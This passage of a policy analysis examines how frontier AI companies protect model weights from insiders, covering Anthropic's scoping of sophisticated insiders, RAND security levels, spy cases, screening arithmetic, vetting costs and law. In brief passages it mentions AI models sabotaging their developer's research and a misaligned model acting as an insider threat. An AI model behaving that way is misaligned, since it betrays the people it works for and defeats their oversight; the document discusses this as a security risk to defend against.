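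Anthropic then used a footnote to narrow which insiders ASL-3 security had to stop. From 14 May 2025, it excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who, unlike "basic" ones, have permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights or can request it. It also excluded "state-compromised" insiders, such as an employee whom a foreign government has recruited. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

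An ordinary engineer who can request temporary access to those systems counts as "sophisticated" here, regardless of skill and even if no government is involved. If Linwei Ding had worked at Anthropic with that kind of access, he would have been out of scope.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a reusable trick for getting past a model's safeguards, than from theft. It also thought the number of employees able to steal a model was too small to affect the risk much. For models that can do AI research, its main concern was that the model itself would sabotage the company's work.

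The jailbreak argument is weak. Anthropic can often patch a jailbreak, but it could not recall weights that one employee stole and posted online, which would give everyone a model without safeguards. If theft mattered so little, there would also be less reason to keep criminal hackers in scope. The small number of employees is a better argument, but its strength depends on the number. At the invented 0.5 percent risk from earlier, if 100 people could request access, there would be a 39 percent chance each year that at least one would help a thief.

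In 2025 Anthropic argued that ASL-3 did not need protection against sophisticated insiders, but by February 2026 it was admitting that it could not yet provide this protection. In a risk report quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, it wrote that defending against such insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and issued another in August, so its position may have changed.

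Anthropic had still planned some controls on insiders. Its update log for the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes non-binding plans from October 2024 for several internal "clearance levels", an insider threat programme that encourages staff to report risks, fake model weights as bait, and a requirement that more than one person approve access to the real weights. The clearance levels are the company's own grades of access and involve no government decision. The plans restrict and monitor what employees do but do not mention background checks, though Anthropic may run them anyway.

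### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026 as version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, so the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps this split.

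| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
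| Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Research much stronger security; log all critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems | Security roughly in line with SL4; controls on even the most privileged insiders |

Anthropic commits itself to something like the last column only for models that cross the threshold in the bottom row, and only if it has a clear lead over every competitor or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. In either situation, it would delay development if necessary. The commitment doesn't cover a close race in which some competitors have weak security.

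SL4 may also be too low for Anthropic's goal. For the most capable models, Anthropic wants developers to show that theft of the weights, even by a top-tier state, would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Under RAND's definitions, that goal is closer to SL5, because SL4 covers only *standard* state operations. But Anthropic also says that security should match the strongest plausible attacker outside an industry-wide safety regime, which could raise the requirement.

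Anthropic's recommendation on insiders covers misuse and secret changes to a model as well as theft. It calls for a policy on internal use, backed by compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring that even the CEO could not easily get around. It does not mention vetting, which is reasonable for the most senior people, since a company's security team could hardly vet its own chief executive and turn them down.

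Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out nearer-term security goals, which the company describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic redacts the public version, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers, but shares the full version with every full-time employee, so a foreign agent hired full-time could read it.

### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external", according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The quoted wording does not specify which insiders the safeguards should stop. "Internal" could mean a contractor with a grudge or a senior researcher working for a foreign intelligence service, and stopping the researcher would require much stronger protections.

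OpenAI also ties security to capability. A model that has reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, needs additional safety and security controls during development, even if it is never released. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay by a co-author of the risk-reporting paper, welcomes this principle but finds the details of the extra controls vague or missing. It also points out that some internal models may never be evaluated, so OpenAI might not discover that one had crossed the threshold.

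Meta's position is less clear. The risk-reporting paper cites the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but not Meta's, as evidence that developers recognise insider threats. That omission alone does not show that Meta has no threshold for insiders.

### Which level have companies reached?

AI companies have not published their RAND security levels, so the available figures are outside estimates. The earliest comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish, who had left Anthropic's security team in 2022. He gave an "informed guess" that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3.

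In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most companies were moving into SL3, but said some seemed to be at a much lower level. In spring 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies broadly at SL3.

These estimates suggest progress, but three people made them separately, so the differences may not reflect change. The 2026 estimate has the most visible evidence because it draws on Anthropic's February risk report. The report describes one measure that RAND lists at SL4, a rule that only approved software may run. Anthropic also limited how much data could leave its network, though it did not enforce the limit in hardware as SL4 requires. Both measures are technical, and none of the three estimates separately assesses background checks or insider threat programmes.

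An SL3 estimate also fits poorly with Anthropic's own account. RAND's SL3 should stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, but the same February report put sophisticated insiders out of scope. Anthropic could have been close to SL3 against outside hackers but short of it against its own staff.

The essay also cites a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview, a model then available only to selected partners, through a third-party contractor to which Anthropic had given access. The essay does not report any theft of weights, but the breach shows that a company can give access to people whom its employee checks do not cover.

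### Reporting on vetting to regulators

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, published in April 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, aims to give regulators more information by having developers show them their evidence. It proposes one format for reports under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two state laws require developers to describe how they manage the risks of using their models internally, and to follow their own plans, but set no minimum standard. Companies that sign the EU code must protect against insider threats.

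The authors sort the evidence on insiders into means, motive and opportunity, and put vetting under motive. A developer would report:

- how it checks candidates for high-risk roles before hiring them
- any breaches of security rules by employees or contractors, whether or not they meant harm
- how it flags, reviews and responds to worrying behaviour
- totals, such as the number of people flagged, where employment and privacy law allows

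Under opportunity, the developer would report roughly how many people have each kind of access, including access to the weights and to versions of a model with fewer safety filters. These may be the most useful figures in the report, since the risk of theft depends heavily on them. The developer would send all this to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing it could help a malicious insider, so outsiders would still be unable to compare companies.

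A low number of flagged staff, which the paper treats as reassuring, could also mean that a company barely monitors its people, so a regulator would need to know how well the company detects problems. The paper does ask for security tests that simulate insiders, which would help a regulator interpret the number.

The authors accept that vetting cannot rule out foreign agents, so a developer would also have to show that its access limits and monitoring would work against an employee helped by a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic excluded that case from ASL-3.

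## Would clearance-like vetting stop a recruited or planted employee?

Governments run security clearances largely to stop recruited and planted employees, so the record of cleared spies is the best available evidence on whether similar vetting by an AI company would stop them. Spies have passed government checks that go further than an AI company's could, though the checks have also caught some.

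### Spies who passed and spies who did not

Ana Montes, one of RAND's examples, was already working for Cuba when she began the career that made her valuable. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig 2017) describes how Marta Rita Velazquez, a fellow student and Cuban agent, befriended and recruited her in 1984. In March 1985 the two flew to Madrid, picked up false passports, and travelled on to Cuba through Prague. Cuban officers taught them to receive coded radio messages and gave them practice polygraphs to help them pass real ones. Montes later became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and she reported to Cuba for 17 years.

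An investigator who checked her travel would presumably have found a trip to Spain. Her motive was political, so a search for debts would not have revealed it.

Robert Hanssen, by contrast, had been an FBI agent for about three years when he first sold secrets to the Soviet Union, in 1979, so a check at hiring could not have found any spying. He said his motive was money, which financial checks are meant to detect. Yet he went on to become, in a description RAND quotes, "the most damaging spy in Bureau history".

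Kendall Myers was already a Cuban agent when he obtained his clearances. A Cuban intelligence official recruited him and his wife Gwendolyn in the late 1970s and told him to find a job in Washington with access to secrets. The couple spied for 30 years. Myers became a State Department professor and analyst in 1985. He held a Secret clearance and later a Top Secret clearance with SCI access, the kind of approval that the top tier of the SL5 Standard is modeled on.

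Vetting probably stopped Glenn Shriver, a young American whom Chinese intelligence officers paid a total of $70,000 to seek US government jobs. He failed the State Department's entrance examination twice and applied to the CIA in 2007. On his application he denied contact with foreign representatives and hid a trip to China. The authorities arrested him in June 2010, before he had seen any classified documents. Herbig thinks the CIA had probably seen through his lies well before his final interviews and polygraph. A private company would have few ways to catch such lies.

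Checks on existing staff have also helped catch spies. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and failed a routine polygraph in October 1995. Investigators then put him under surveillance, examined his travel and finances, and arrested him in November 1996. By then he had given Russia the names and assignments of every CIA trainee he had worked with. A spy may need to copy model weights only once, so a check that catches them after a year or two could come too late.

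### Most known spies turned after they were hired

Herbig's study for PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre, used public sources on 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences from 1947 to 2015. Of these, 186 committed what she calls classic espionage, which mostly means passing classified information to a foreign government or trying to. When they began, 134 of the 186 (72 percent) held a security clearance. Another ten relied on a clearance they used to have, and 20 used an accomplice's access.

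The study shows that the government had examined and approved most of these spies before they began spying, but this does not mean that vetting fails 72 percent of the time. People usually need a clearance to reach classified information, so most who betray it will hold one. The study also doesn't count the people whom investigators turned down, or who never applied because they expected to fail.

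Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, reach a similar conclusion from the wider history of insiders, which they use to think about AI systems that might betray an organisation. Most known human insiders became active after joining, and deliberate infiltration is less common. Infiltrators may be undercounted, however, because an agent with a prepared career and professional training is probably harder to catch than a colleague with a grievance. Martin and Mercer also caution that the evidence for many personnel security practices is limited.

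A check at enlistment could not have found Ariel Weinmann's grievance against the US Navy, because it developed after he joined. He enlisted in 2003, looking for adventure and "a degree of honor", and served on a submarine. He came to resent the Navy, and his fiancée left him. In July 2005 he deserted with a stolen laptop containing classified files, and he later handed a missile manual to the Russian embassy in Vienna.

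Foreign services also start only a minority of these cases. Among the 67 offenders who began after 1990, 60 percent volunteered and 40 percent were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60 percent of the recruits, or about a quarter of all the offenders, and family or friends recruited the other recruits. Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat* gives a similar proportion for an earlier period. About 75 percent of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage over 20 years had either volunteered or joined a close American friend who had.

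Volunteers are probably over-represented in such counts because their own actions expose them. In 1985 Randy Jeffries, a messenger in Washington, took classified papers to the Soviet Military Office, and the FBI noticed his visits and arrested him in a sting. A recruit whose handlers arrange careful meetings abroad takes fewer risks of this kind. Volunteers are still a problem for any company that relies on checks at hiring, because someone who has not yet decided to approach a foreign government has no handler, secret payments or suspicious travel for an investigator to find.

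### Screening when spies are rare

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when very few of the people tested are guilty. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of polygraph screening for staff at US Energy Department laboratories, illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence supports.

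If examiners set a strict threshold, the test catches eight of the ten spies but also fails 1,598 loyal employees, about 200 for every spy caught. With a lenient threshold, it fails only 39 loyal employees but misses eight of the ten spies. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so examiners need a better test to reduce both.

The logic of the polygraph calculation also applies to any other method that sorts people into suspicious and unsuspicious, including interviews and questionnaires. Nobody has good figures for how accurate those two methods are at finding spies. The National Research Council thought combining several methods would probably do better than the polygraph alone, but it found no serious studies of such combinations.

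The review also found reason to fear that people can learn to beat the polygraph, particularly agents with a strong incentive and a state behind them, as Montes had. A test's average accuracy may therefore overstate how well it detects them. The review found no explicit, plausible theory linking past misconduct, such as drug use, to a later disclosure of secrets. Clearance forms ask about such conduct, and it may well be relevant to reliability, but that does not make it a good predictor of espionage.

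### An example with 2,000 employees

The same reasoning applies to an AI company. Suppose one in every 1,000 staff is a foreign agent when the company screens them, and screening catches half of the agents but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but the two error rates lie between the suspicious and lenient settings in the polygraph calculation.

With 2,000 staff, the company should expect two agents. Screening catches one of them and flags 100 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 100 is an agent. The company must investigate everyone it flags further or lose 100 innocent employees to remove one agent.

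A missed agent is the greater danger. After screening, each person has a 0.05 percent chance of being an agent who got through. The chance that at least one agent remains among 2,000 people is 1 − 0.9995^2000, or about 63 percent. The table compares this with a company that gives access to only 40 people.

| | 2,000 people with access | 40 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged | 100 | 2 |
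| Chance of at least one agent, without screening | 86% | 4% |
| Chance of at least one agent, after screening | 63% | 2% |
| Chance of at least two agents, after screening | 26% | 0.02% |

Limiting access to 40 people without any screening reduces the risk far more than screening all 2,000. Screening those 40 still halves the remaining risk, and it raises only two false alarms, few enough for the company to investigate each one thoroughly.

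The rate of one agent in 1,000 may look high. Taylor and Snow (2010) estimate that fewer than 0.001 percent of people with classified access, or one in 100,000, ever commit treason. At that rate, 100 companies of 2,000 people would flag about 10,000 innocent employees to catch a single agent. But the estimate counts only known traitors, in a population the government had already vetted. A state interested in frontier AI would also have only a handful of companies to target, whereas a government's secrets are spread across a vast workforce.

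The US Energy Department cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the suspicious setting in the polygraph calculation, that change would reduce the number of loyal employees who fail from about 3,200 to 400 or fewer.

### What a second person adds, and what weakens it

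With a two-person rule, the 40-person company is in serious danger only if at least two agents got through screening, and the chance of that is about one in 5,000. The rule helps the 2,000-person company much less, because the chance that at least two got through is still 26 percent.

These figures again assume that agents arrive independently. If an agent already inside has a 10 percent chance of winning over one of the other 39, the chance of having two agents among the 40 is 10 percent of 2 percent, or 0.2 percent. That is still low, but ten times the figure for independent agents.

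The spy cases give some support to both sides of the argument over a two-person rule. Herbig counts 20 spies who, like Gwendolyn Myers, had no access of their own and used an accomplice's. A two-person rule would have obstructed these partnerships because only one partner was inside. But friends and relatives are common recruiters, and colleagues who work together every day in a small, closed group have ample opportunity to become friends. Velazquez kept looking for new agents for Cuba after she had recruited Montes.

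Suppose a state also concentrated its efforts on the 40, so that one in 40 was an agent instead of one in 1,000. After screening, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one agent remained and about a 9 percent chance that two or more did. Screening would also become more informative, because about one in five flagged people would be an agent.

Recruitment after hiring does the most to reduce the benefit of screening. Suppose that each of the 40 also has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming an agent in every later year. Screening at hiring halves the risk on the first day, but after five years it lowers the chance that at least one of them is an agent only from 21 percent to about 20 percent.

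If the company screens the 40 every year and each screening catches half of the agents then present, the chance of an undetected agent falls to about 4 percent after the fifth annual check. This assumes that an agent who passes once has an even chance of failing next time, but someone trained to pass will probably keep passing. An agent may also steal the weights between checks. Repeated screening produces more false alarms. A loyal employee who faces six screenings, each with a separate 5 percent chance of a wrong flag, has about a one in four chance of being flagged at least once. Within five years, the company would have placed roughly ten of its 40 most trusted people under suspicion.

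### How few people should have access?

The arithmetic supports the experts who told RAND that a company must cut access to the weights to the low tens of people. Their dispute with the experts who opposed such a cut depends partly on what counts as access, because RAND's SL3 limits are in the low tens only for people who may copy the weights.

The restricted interfaces that RAND recommends keep the inner group small, but they shift part of the risk to the interface. In the example, 1,960 of the 2,000 staff now reach the model only through an interface, and there is about a 62 percent chance that at least one of them is an agent whom screening missed. If each such agent had a 5 percent chance of getting the weights out through the interface, the company's total risk would be about 7 percent, of which only 2 percentage points would come from the inner group. Cutting that group from 40 people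 to 20 would lower the total to about 6 percent, while making the interface twice as hard to defeat would lower it to about 4 percent. Experts who insist on limiting direct access to the low tens of people are right if direct access is the main danger, but a company with a weak interface would reduce its risk more by strengthening the interface first.

Experts disagree about how strong an interface can be. RAND reports a heated debate about limiting how much data systems with access to the weights can send out. Some experts considered such limits extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, which they saw as a major improvement that was feasible in the near term, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

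The number of authorised people can also understate how many could reach the weights. Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. A company that lists 40 custodians therefore needs to check who else could reach the weights, including administrators who can change the list.

Kendall Myers often memorised documents at the State Department or took notes on them, and his wife typed up the contents at home. Nobody could steal model weights that way, but the method would work just as well for research ideas, and neither a restricted interface nor a two-person rule would prevent it.

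### Deterrence and monitoring

Besides catching agents, a demanding vetting process may discourage risky people from applying, lead applicants to admit something, or make employees reconsider wrongdoing. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening probably has some value of this kind. The worked example leaves out this value because it counts only the agents whom screening catches.

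The test can have this value even if it is inaccurate, as long as people believe it works. The review found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is one. There are many anecdotes about admissions, but the review found no direct scientific evidence of their value, and it concluded that proof of a test's inaccuracy would probably undermine the effect eventually. Deterrence is also likely to work best on opportunists who might sell secrets on impulse, and less well on agents whose state has prepared them with practice polygraphs.

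Vetting can also help a company monitor its staff. Once an employee has listed foreign contacts, debts and outside jobs, the security team can compare those answers with later behaviour, and it can remove access over a false answer even when nobody can prove espionage. But this fails if the company cannot check the answers independently. Benjamin Bishop, a US defence contractor with a TS/SCI clearance, had to report his contacts with foreign nationals. He disguised his relationship with a Chinese graduate student by giving a masculine version of her name on the form, and he passed her classified information.

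Nicholson's case is the better model. His failed polygraph did not prove anything by itself, but it led investigators to examine his travel and finances, where they found evidence against him. The National Research Council recommended using positive results this way, to trigger a detailed investigation and not as a basis for action against an employee. An AI company that copied this approach would need enough investigators to follow up its false alarms and good records of what its staff did on its systems.

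The greater concern in the review was that officials who trust a test too much may relax other precautions for the people who pass, such as repeat investigations and everyday vigilance. In the worked example, a company that gave all 2,000 staff direct access to the weights because they had passed screening would face a 63 percent chance that one of them was an agent.

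## What would it cost a private company, and is it feasible?

To vet people deeply, a company has to keep the group small, check its members lawfully and persuade them to accept the terms. It would also have to pay investigators and guards, which a frontier AI company can probably afford. It is harder to estimate how much the vetting would slow research, drive candidates to other employers and reduce staff's trust in their managers, and experts disagree sharply about how large these effects would be.

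### Where the experts disagreed

Some of RAND's interviewees wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter and others wanted it slightly looser. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was already enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation.

Eight of the 38 attack methods are a problem for the first group, because RAND scored them as probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. Two of the eight, planting an agent and gaining leverage over the whole company, work through people. SL3 includes no measures against leverage, and its main defense against a planted agent is a background check of unspecified depth.

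The second group is pessimistic only about OC5, the top class. Even if they are right, a company could still gain from SL4, because top-priority operations are rare and stopping most standard operations would leave it better off.

The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. At SL4, the security team can veto product, network and workplace decisions, even commercially important ones, and the company is asked to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. Estimates varied widely on how useful, necessary or costly such measures would be.

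The experts give little guidance to a company that wants to save money by adopting only the most important measures. They agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones improve security most.

### Does meeting a level make a company secure?

A more basic criticism is that formal levels treat security as enforcing a policy. A company can enforce every rule and still lose its weights, because nobody knows how to write rules that cover everything a state might try. Critics also doubt that companies will adopt the hardest rules. When a security specialist says only complete isolation will do, managers tend to refuse, install something weaker and call it equivalent.

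Staff vetting is especially prone to this kind of substitution. The SL5 Standard calls its top tier of private vetting a "clearance", so an executive who hears that all custodians are cleared may wrongly assume that they have been checked against intelligence files.

The SL5 Task Force admits that private vetting is limited, but people who rely on the label benefit from that warning only if they have read it.

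A better reply is to test the defences directly. At SL4, RAND wants the company to place software that keeps trying to copy itself out next to the weights, and to have a team look for ways to smuggle information out. A company could test its vetting similarly by sending in applicants with invented careers and counting how many pass. This would show how well the vetting detects false histories, but not how well it detects an agent whose career is real.

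Some critics argue that no measures could reliably protect model weights in daily use from a determined state for two years. If they are right, a company should also plan for what to do after a theft. Delaying a theft is still worth paying for, because a model stolen after two years is worth much less than one stolen after two months.

### The cost of checking people

RAND says the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger, at SL3, and about 100 or more people at SL4. Each level keeps the rules of the levels below, so a company with 5,000 employees would need 250 security staff at either level. If each cost $500,000 a year, a figure made up for illustration, the team would cost $125 million a year, more than the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4.

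Few of those people would vet anyone, so the table estimates the vetting work separately. It assumes that an investigator spends 60 hours checking one person, including interviews with them and their references, and costs $250,000 a year for 1,800 hours of work. These inputs are also invented, but the 13-month interval is the one the SL5 Standard sets for its top tier.

| People vetted | Investigators needed to check everyone in six months | Investigators needed to rescreen everyone every 13 months | Yearly cost of rescreening |
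|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 1 | $0.3 million |
| 500 | 33 | 15 | $3.8 million |
| 2,000 | 133 | 62 | $15 million |

Even the largest programme would cost little by the standards of a frontier AI company. Finding 133 competent investigators at short notice would be the harder problem. If each check took twice as long, all the figures would double, but the 40-person programme would still need only about five investigators for its first round.

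Other parts of the programme cost more than the checks. The task force counts a vetting pipeline, continuous operations, legal work, secure rooms and possibly a route to government help among the investments needed for its top tier. Staffing the rooms is also expensive. Keeping two authorised people in one room day and night takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. Three such rooms would need about 25 people, more than a group of 20 custodians could supply.

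A very small group of custodians is safer but hard to run. A company could close the rooms at night, which would delay urgent repairs, or add a few more custodians.

Frontier developers may already be paying much of the cost of the lower levels. RAND says the lower-level measures in its framework for research ideas align closely with practices that most of these developers might already follow.

### What restricted access costs researchers

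If most staff use a model through an interface that prevents copying of its weights, few of them need deep vetting. This is the best reply to the objection that vetting would burden the whole company, but the interface shifts some of that burden to research.

Many existing workflows would have to change. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally gives full access to the weights, so it doesn't meet the requirements for any interface that SL3 allows. At SL4, the most widely used machine learning platforms would probably fail the security review because they depend on so much outside code. Securing or replacing them would take a very large effort.

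Limits on output may be less burdensome than they sound. RAND estimates that a person can read no more than about 100 bits per second, or about 7 MB in a 160-hour working month. Its example quota of 1 GB a month is about 140 times that. Under the stricter ceiling of 1 percent of a 1 TB model per year, shared by 50 researchers, each would still get about 17 MB a month, more than they could read.

A researcher who runs the analysis on the protected machine and reads the results would rarely reach either limit, but one who normally copies large files to another computer for analysis would reach the stricter limit almost at once. This difference may explain why some experts called output limits nearly harmless and others crippling. RAND accepts that companies may need new tools to communicate results with less data and to keep researchers from using up their quotas by accident.

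Delays are harder to avoid. From SL3 up, security staff must review any sensitive action beforehand, which RAND says may cause a significant delay. At SL5, the company is not allowed to connect an outside device to its isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. That rule would be particularly expensive for a company that earns its revenue by running models for customers around the clock.

### What the law lets a company check

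SIFMA's *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2024), from a trade association for US securities firms, says US privacy and employment law generally allows employers to take steps to protect their assets. State and federal rules on background checks and electronic communications add some procedural hurdles. Laws elsewhere, particularly in the European Union, are more restrictive and may prohibit some of the precautions the guide recommends. A company with a European office may therefore have to run a weaker programme there or deny that office access to the weights.

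California law matters most because most frontier AI companies have their headquarters there. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer uses an outside firm to investigate someone for a job. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get the person's written consent. The person also has a right to request a copy of the report.

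*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article in the online law and national security journal Just Security, quotes Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons said these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A planted agent who read one would learn what the company suspected and perhaps who its sources were.

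The law does not forbid the check, though, and the right to a copy matters because most people flagged by screening are innocent and can't correct a report they can't see. A company might avoid this duty by using its own investigators, but it would have to hire them and check which other rules applied.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* attributes its doubts about monitoring staff in California and Illinois to ICRAA, the California Privacy Rights Act and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, but does not specify which measures would conflict with them. The Illinois law covers data such as fingerprints and face scans, and requires written consent before a company collects them. It would affect a company that used fingerprints to control entry to its protected rooms, but would not stop the company from logging who opened a file.

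Federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff, so a company could not use the kind of routine test that exposed Harold Nicholson.

The largest gap is the company's lack of access to intelligence records, which none of these laws accounts for. Those records may show that an applicant's former supervisor recruits for a foreign intelligence service, which better interviews would not reveal. The SL5 Task Force says its scheme would benefit greatly if the government shared such information.

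The company also judges its own hires, and a manager who has spent months recruiting a famous researcher has a reason to overlook a worrying interview. The company could ask an outside firm to review a sample of its decisions, including some where it accepted someone despite a warning sign. The outside firm would still lack the intelligence records, but it would have no stake in the hire.

### Researchers from other countries

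Limiting the top tier to US citizens would exclude many leading AI researchers. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, that in July 2023 about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad. That figure overstates the share who lack US citizenship, since it includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied overseas. AI companies do not publish their own figures.

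On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The measure was an export control rather than a vetting rule, but it shows how quickly a nationality test can take staff away from their work.

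US law generally forbids employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, and often because of their citizenship, so a company could not simply copy the government's citizens-only rule.

A company could instead judge people by their connections and conduct. US arms-export rules already allow some transfers of controlled material after an employer screens foreign staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals. Just Security recommends that AI companies adapt this approach. Screening is fairer than a ban, but it would still affect people unequally. A researcher born in China who phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, while a colleague secretly in debt to a foreign lender may report no contacts.

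Just Security would also match the depth of the check to the access:

- Most staff would need only a check of their citizenship or immigration status and a comparison with government restriction lists.
- People who query unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would go through a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would get a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and a judgement based on the government's own clearance guidelines.

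The SL5 Standard increases scrutiny with access, but it requires every employee to complete a long disclosure form. A scheme with lighter checks for most staff would cost less, collect fewer private files for a spy to steal and give most candidates less reason to refuse an offer. It would be weaker against someone who joins in a junior role and later moves up, unless the company ran the full check before each promotion that brought greater access.

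Some cases would still need an export licence. Each application covers one foreign person, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Chinese nationals are the least likely to be allowed to do this work, because the licence exceptions for partner countries do not cover them and the government's policy is to deny them licences for weapons-related technical data. Just Security expects companies to exclude some of these employees from tests that try to draw weapons information out of a model, but to let them use models in general.

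Delay and exclusion could harm hiring even if they affect few people. A strong researcher usually has several offers, and China actively recruits researchers, including those with no ties to the country. An article in Just Security argues that a system that presumes every foreigner is a risk would drive away the talent it was meant to protect. The article gives no estimate of how many people would leave, and some researchers might prefer an employer that guards its work well.

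A company that needs only 40 custodians can avoid much of this trouble. If 500 people work on its models and half are not US citizens, it could fill every custodian post from the other 250. However, it might pass over the person who understands the system best, and the remaining researchers could come to see themselves as second-class employees.

### Trust and whistleblowing

A company that asks staff to watch one another, hides some of its monitoring and tests people's honesty will probably lose some goodwill. The effect on whistleblowers is a particular concern because a worried employee can look much like a security threat. For example, a researcher who believes a model is unsafe, argues with managers and saves copies of test results would show the discontent and conflict that NIST lists among the warning signs of insider crime.

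The company could also suspend a critic's access on security grounds, and outsiders would find it hard to judge whether those grounds were real. Post-employment restrictions could make custodians afraid to speak out. A company could reduce these risks by stating in its agreements that nothing in them limits reports to the authorities, and by letting someone outside the security team hear appeals.

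Protecting whistleblowers can also improve security. An employee who can raise a concern with a regulator or an independent board member has less reason to listen to a recruiter offering a false cause. RAND's outside reporting channel, which includes the FBI, covers illegitimate access to the weights, so it would not help an employee with a safety complaint.

At SL2, RAND wants employees to be able to report a lost device easily and without blame, but the threat at SL3 to prosecute even negligent tampering conflicts with that. An engineer who accidentally copied the weights to the wrong server would have good reason to stay quiet when the security team most needs to know. The company could threaten to prosecute only deliberate acts and promise not to punish mistakes that people report promptly.

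### Preparing now and activating later

Many of these costs would be hard to justify for models that a state has little reason to steal. The task force therefore proposes that companies prepare now and apply the strictest rules only when they decide they need them. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the industry will probably not reach SL5 on its current path before AI systems can automate AI research.

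RAND generally advises companies to make the measures at one level work well before paying for the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. But it says a company that must move up several levels within a few years should start early on anything that takes a long time. Vetting a large group takes a long time. In the table's example, checking 500 people takes 33 investigators if the company starts at activation, but 15 if it spreads the work over 13 months. For 40 people the difference is trivial, so a company confident that its group will stay small has less reason to start early.

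The costs may also differ by the time a company activates SL5. The task force envisions a company close to fully automating its AI research, whose models are worth more for internal research than as a service to sell. AI systems would run many of the experiments, so fewer people might need to work near the weights, and the company would lose less revenue by isolating the weights. Insider risk would remain, because the task force also treats a misaligned AI model as an insider threat, though its first draft contains no measures specific to that threat.

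Even a company that prepares in advance cannot be sure its staff will accept the terms. People who joined under ordinary contracts may refuse to disclose their finances, report foreign contacts or accept limits on their next job. If 50 of 500 researchers refused when the requirements took effect, the company would have to move them off its most important work just when it expected an attack. It could reduce that risk by putting the possible terms in job offers now and asking current staff which they would accept.

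## Should the government do the vetting?

Even if an AI company pays for deep vetting and its staff accept it, the company can't see the records most likely to expose a foreign agent. Those records are in intelligence files, and the government decides who may use them. Whether the government should check these files for AI companies depends on how much the checks would add to the companies' own vetting, and on how much power they would give the government over who works on AI.

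### Why the SL5 Task Force offers two paths

The March draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls private vetting "inherently limited" and names three kinds of government help a company might need: classified contracts, information sharing and new legal authority. It does not choose among them, and it asks organisations with experience of private or government vetting for evidence. The task force probably had little choice, because it wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 and they cannot control when Congress passes a law.

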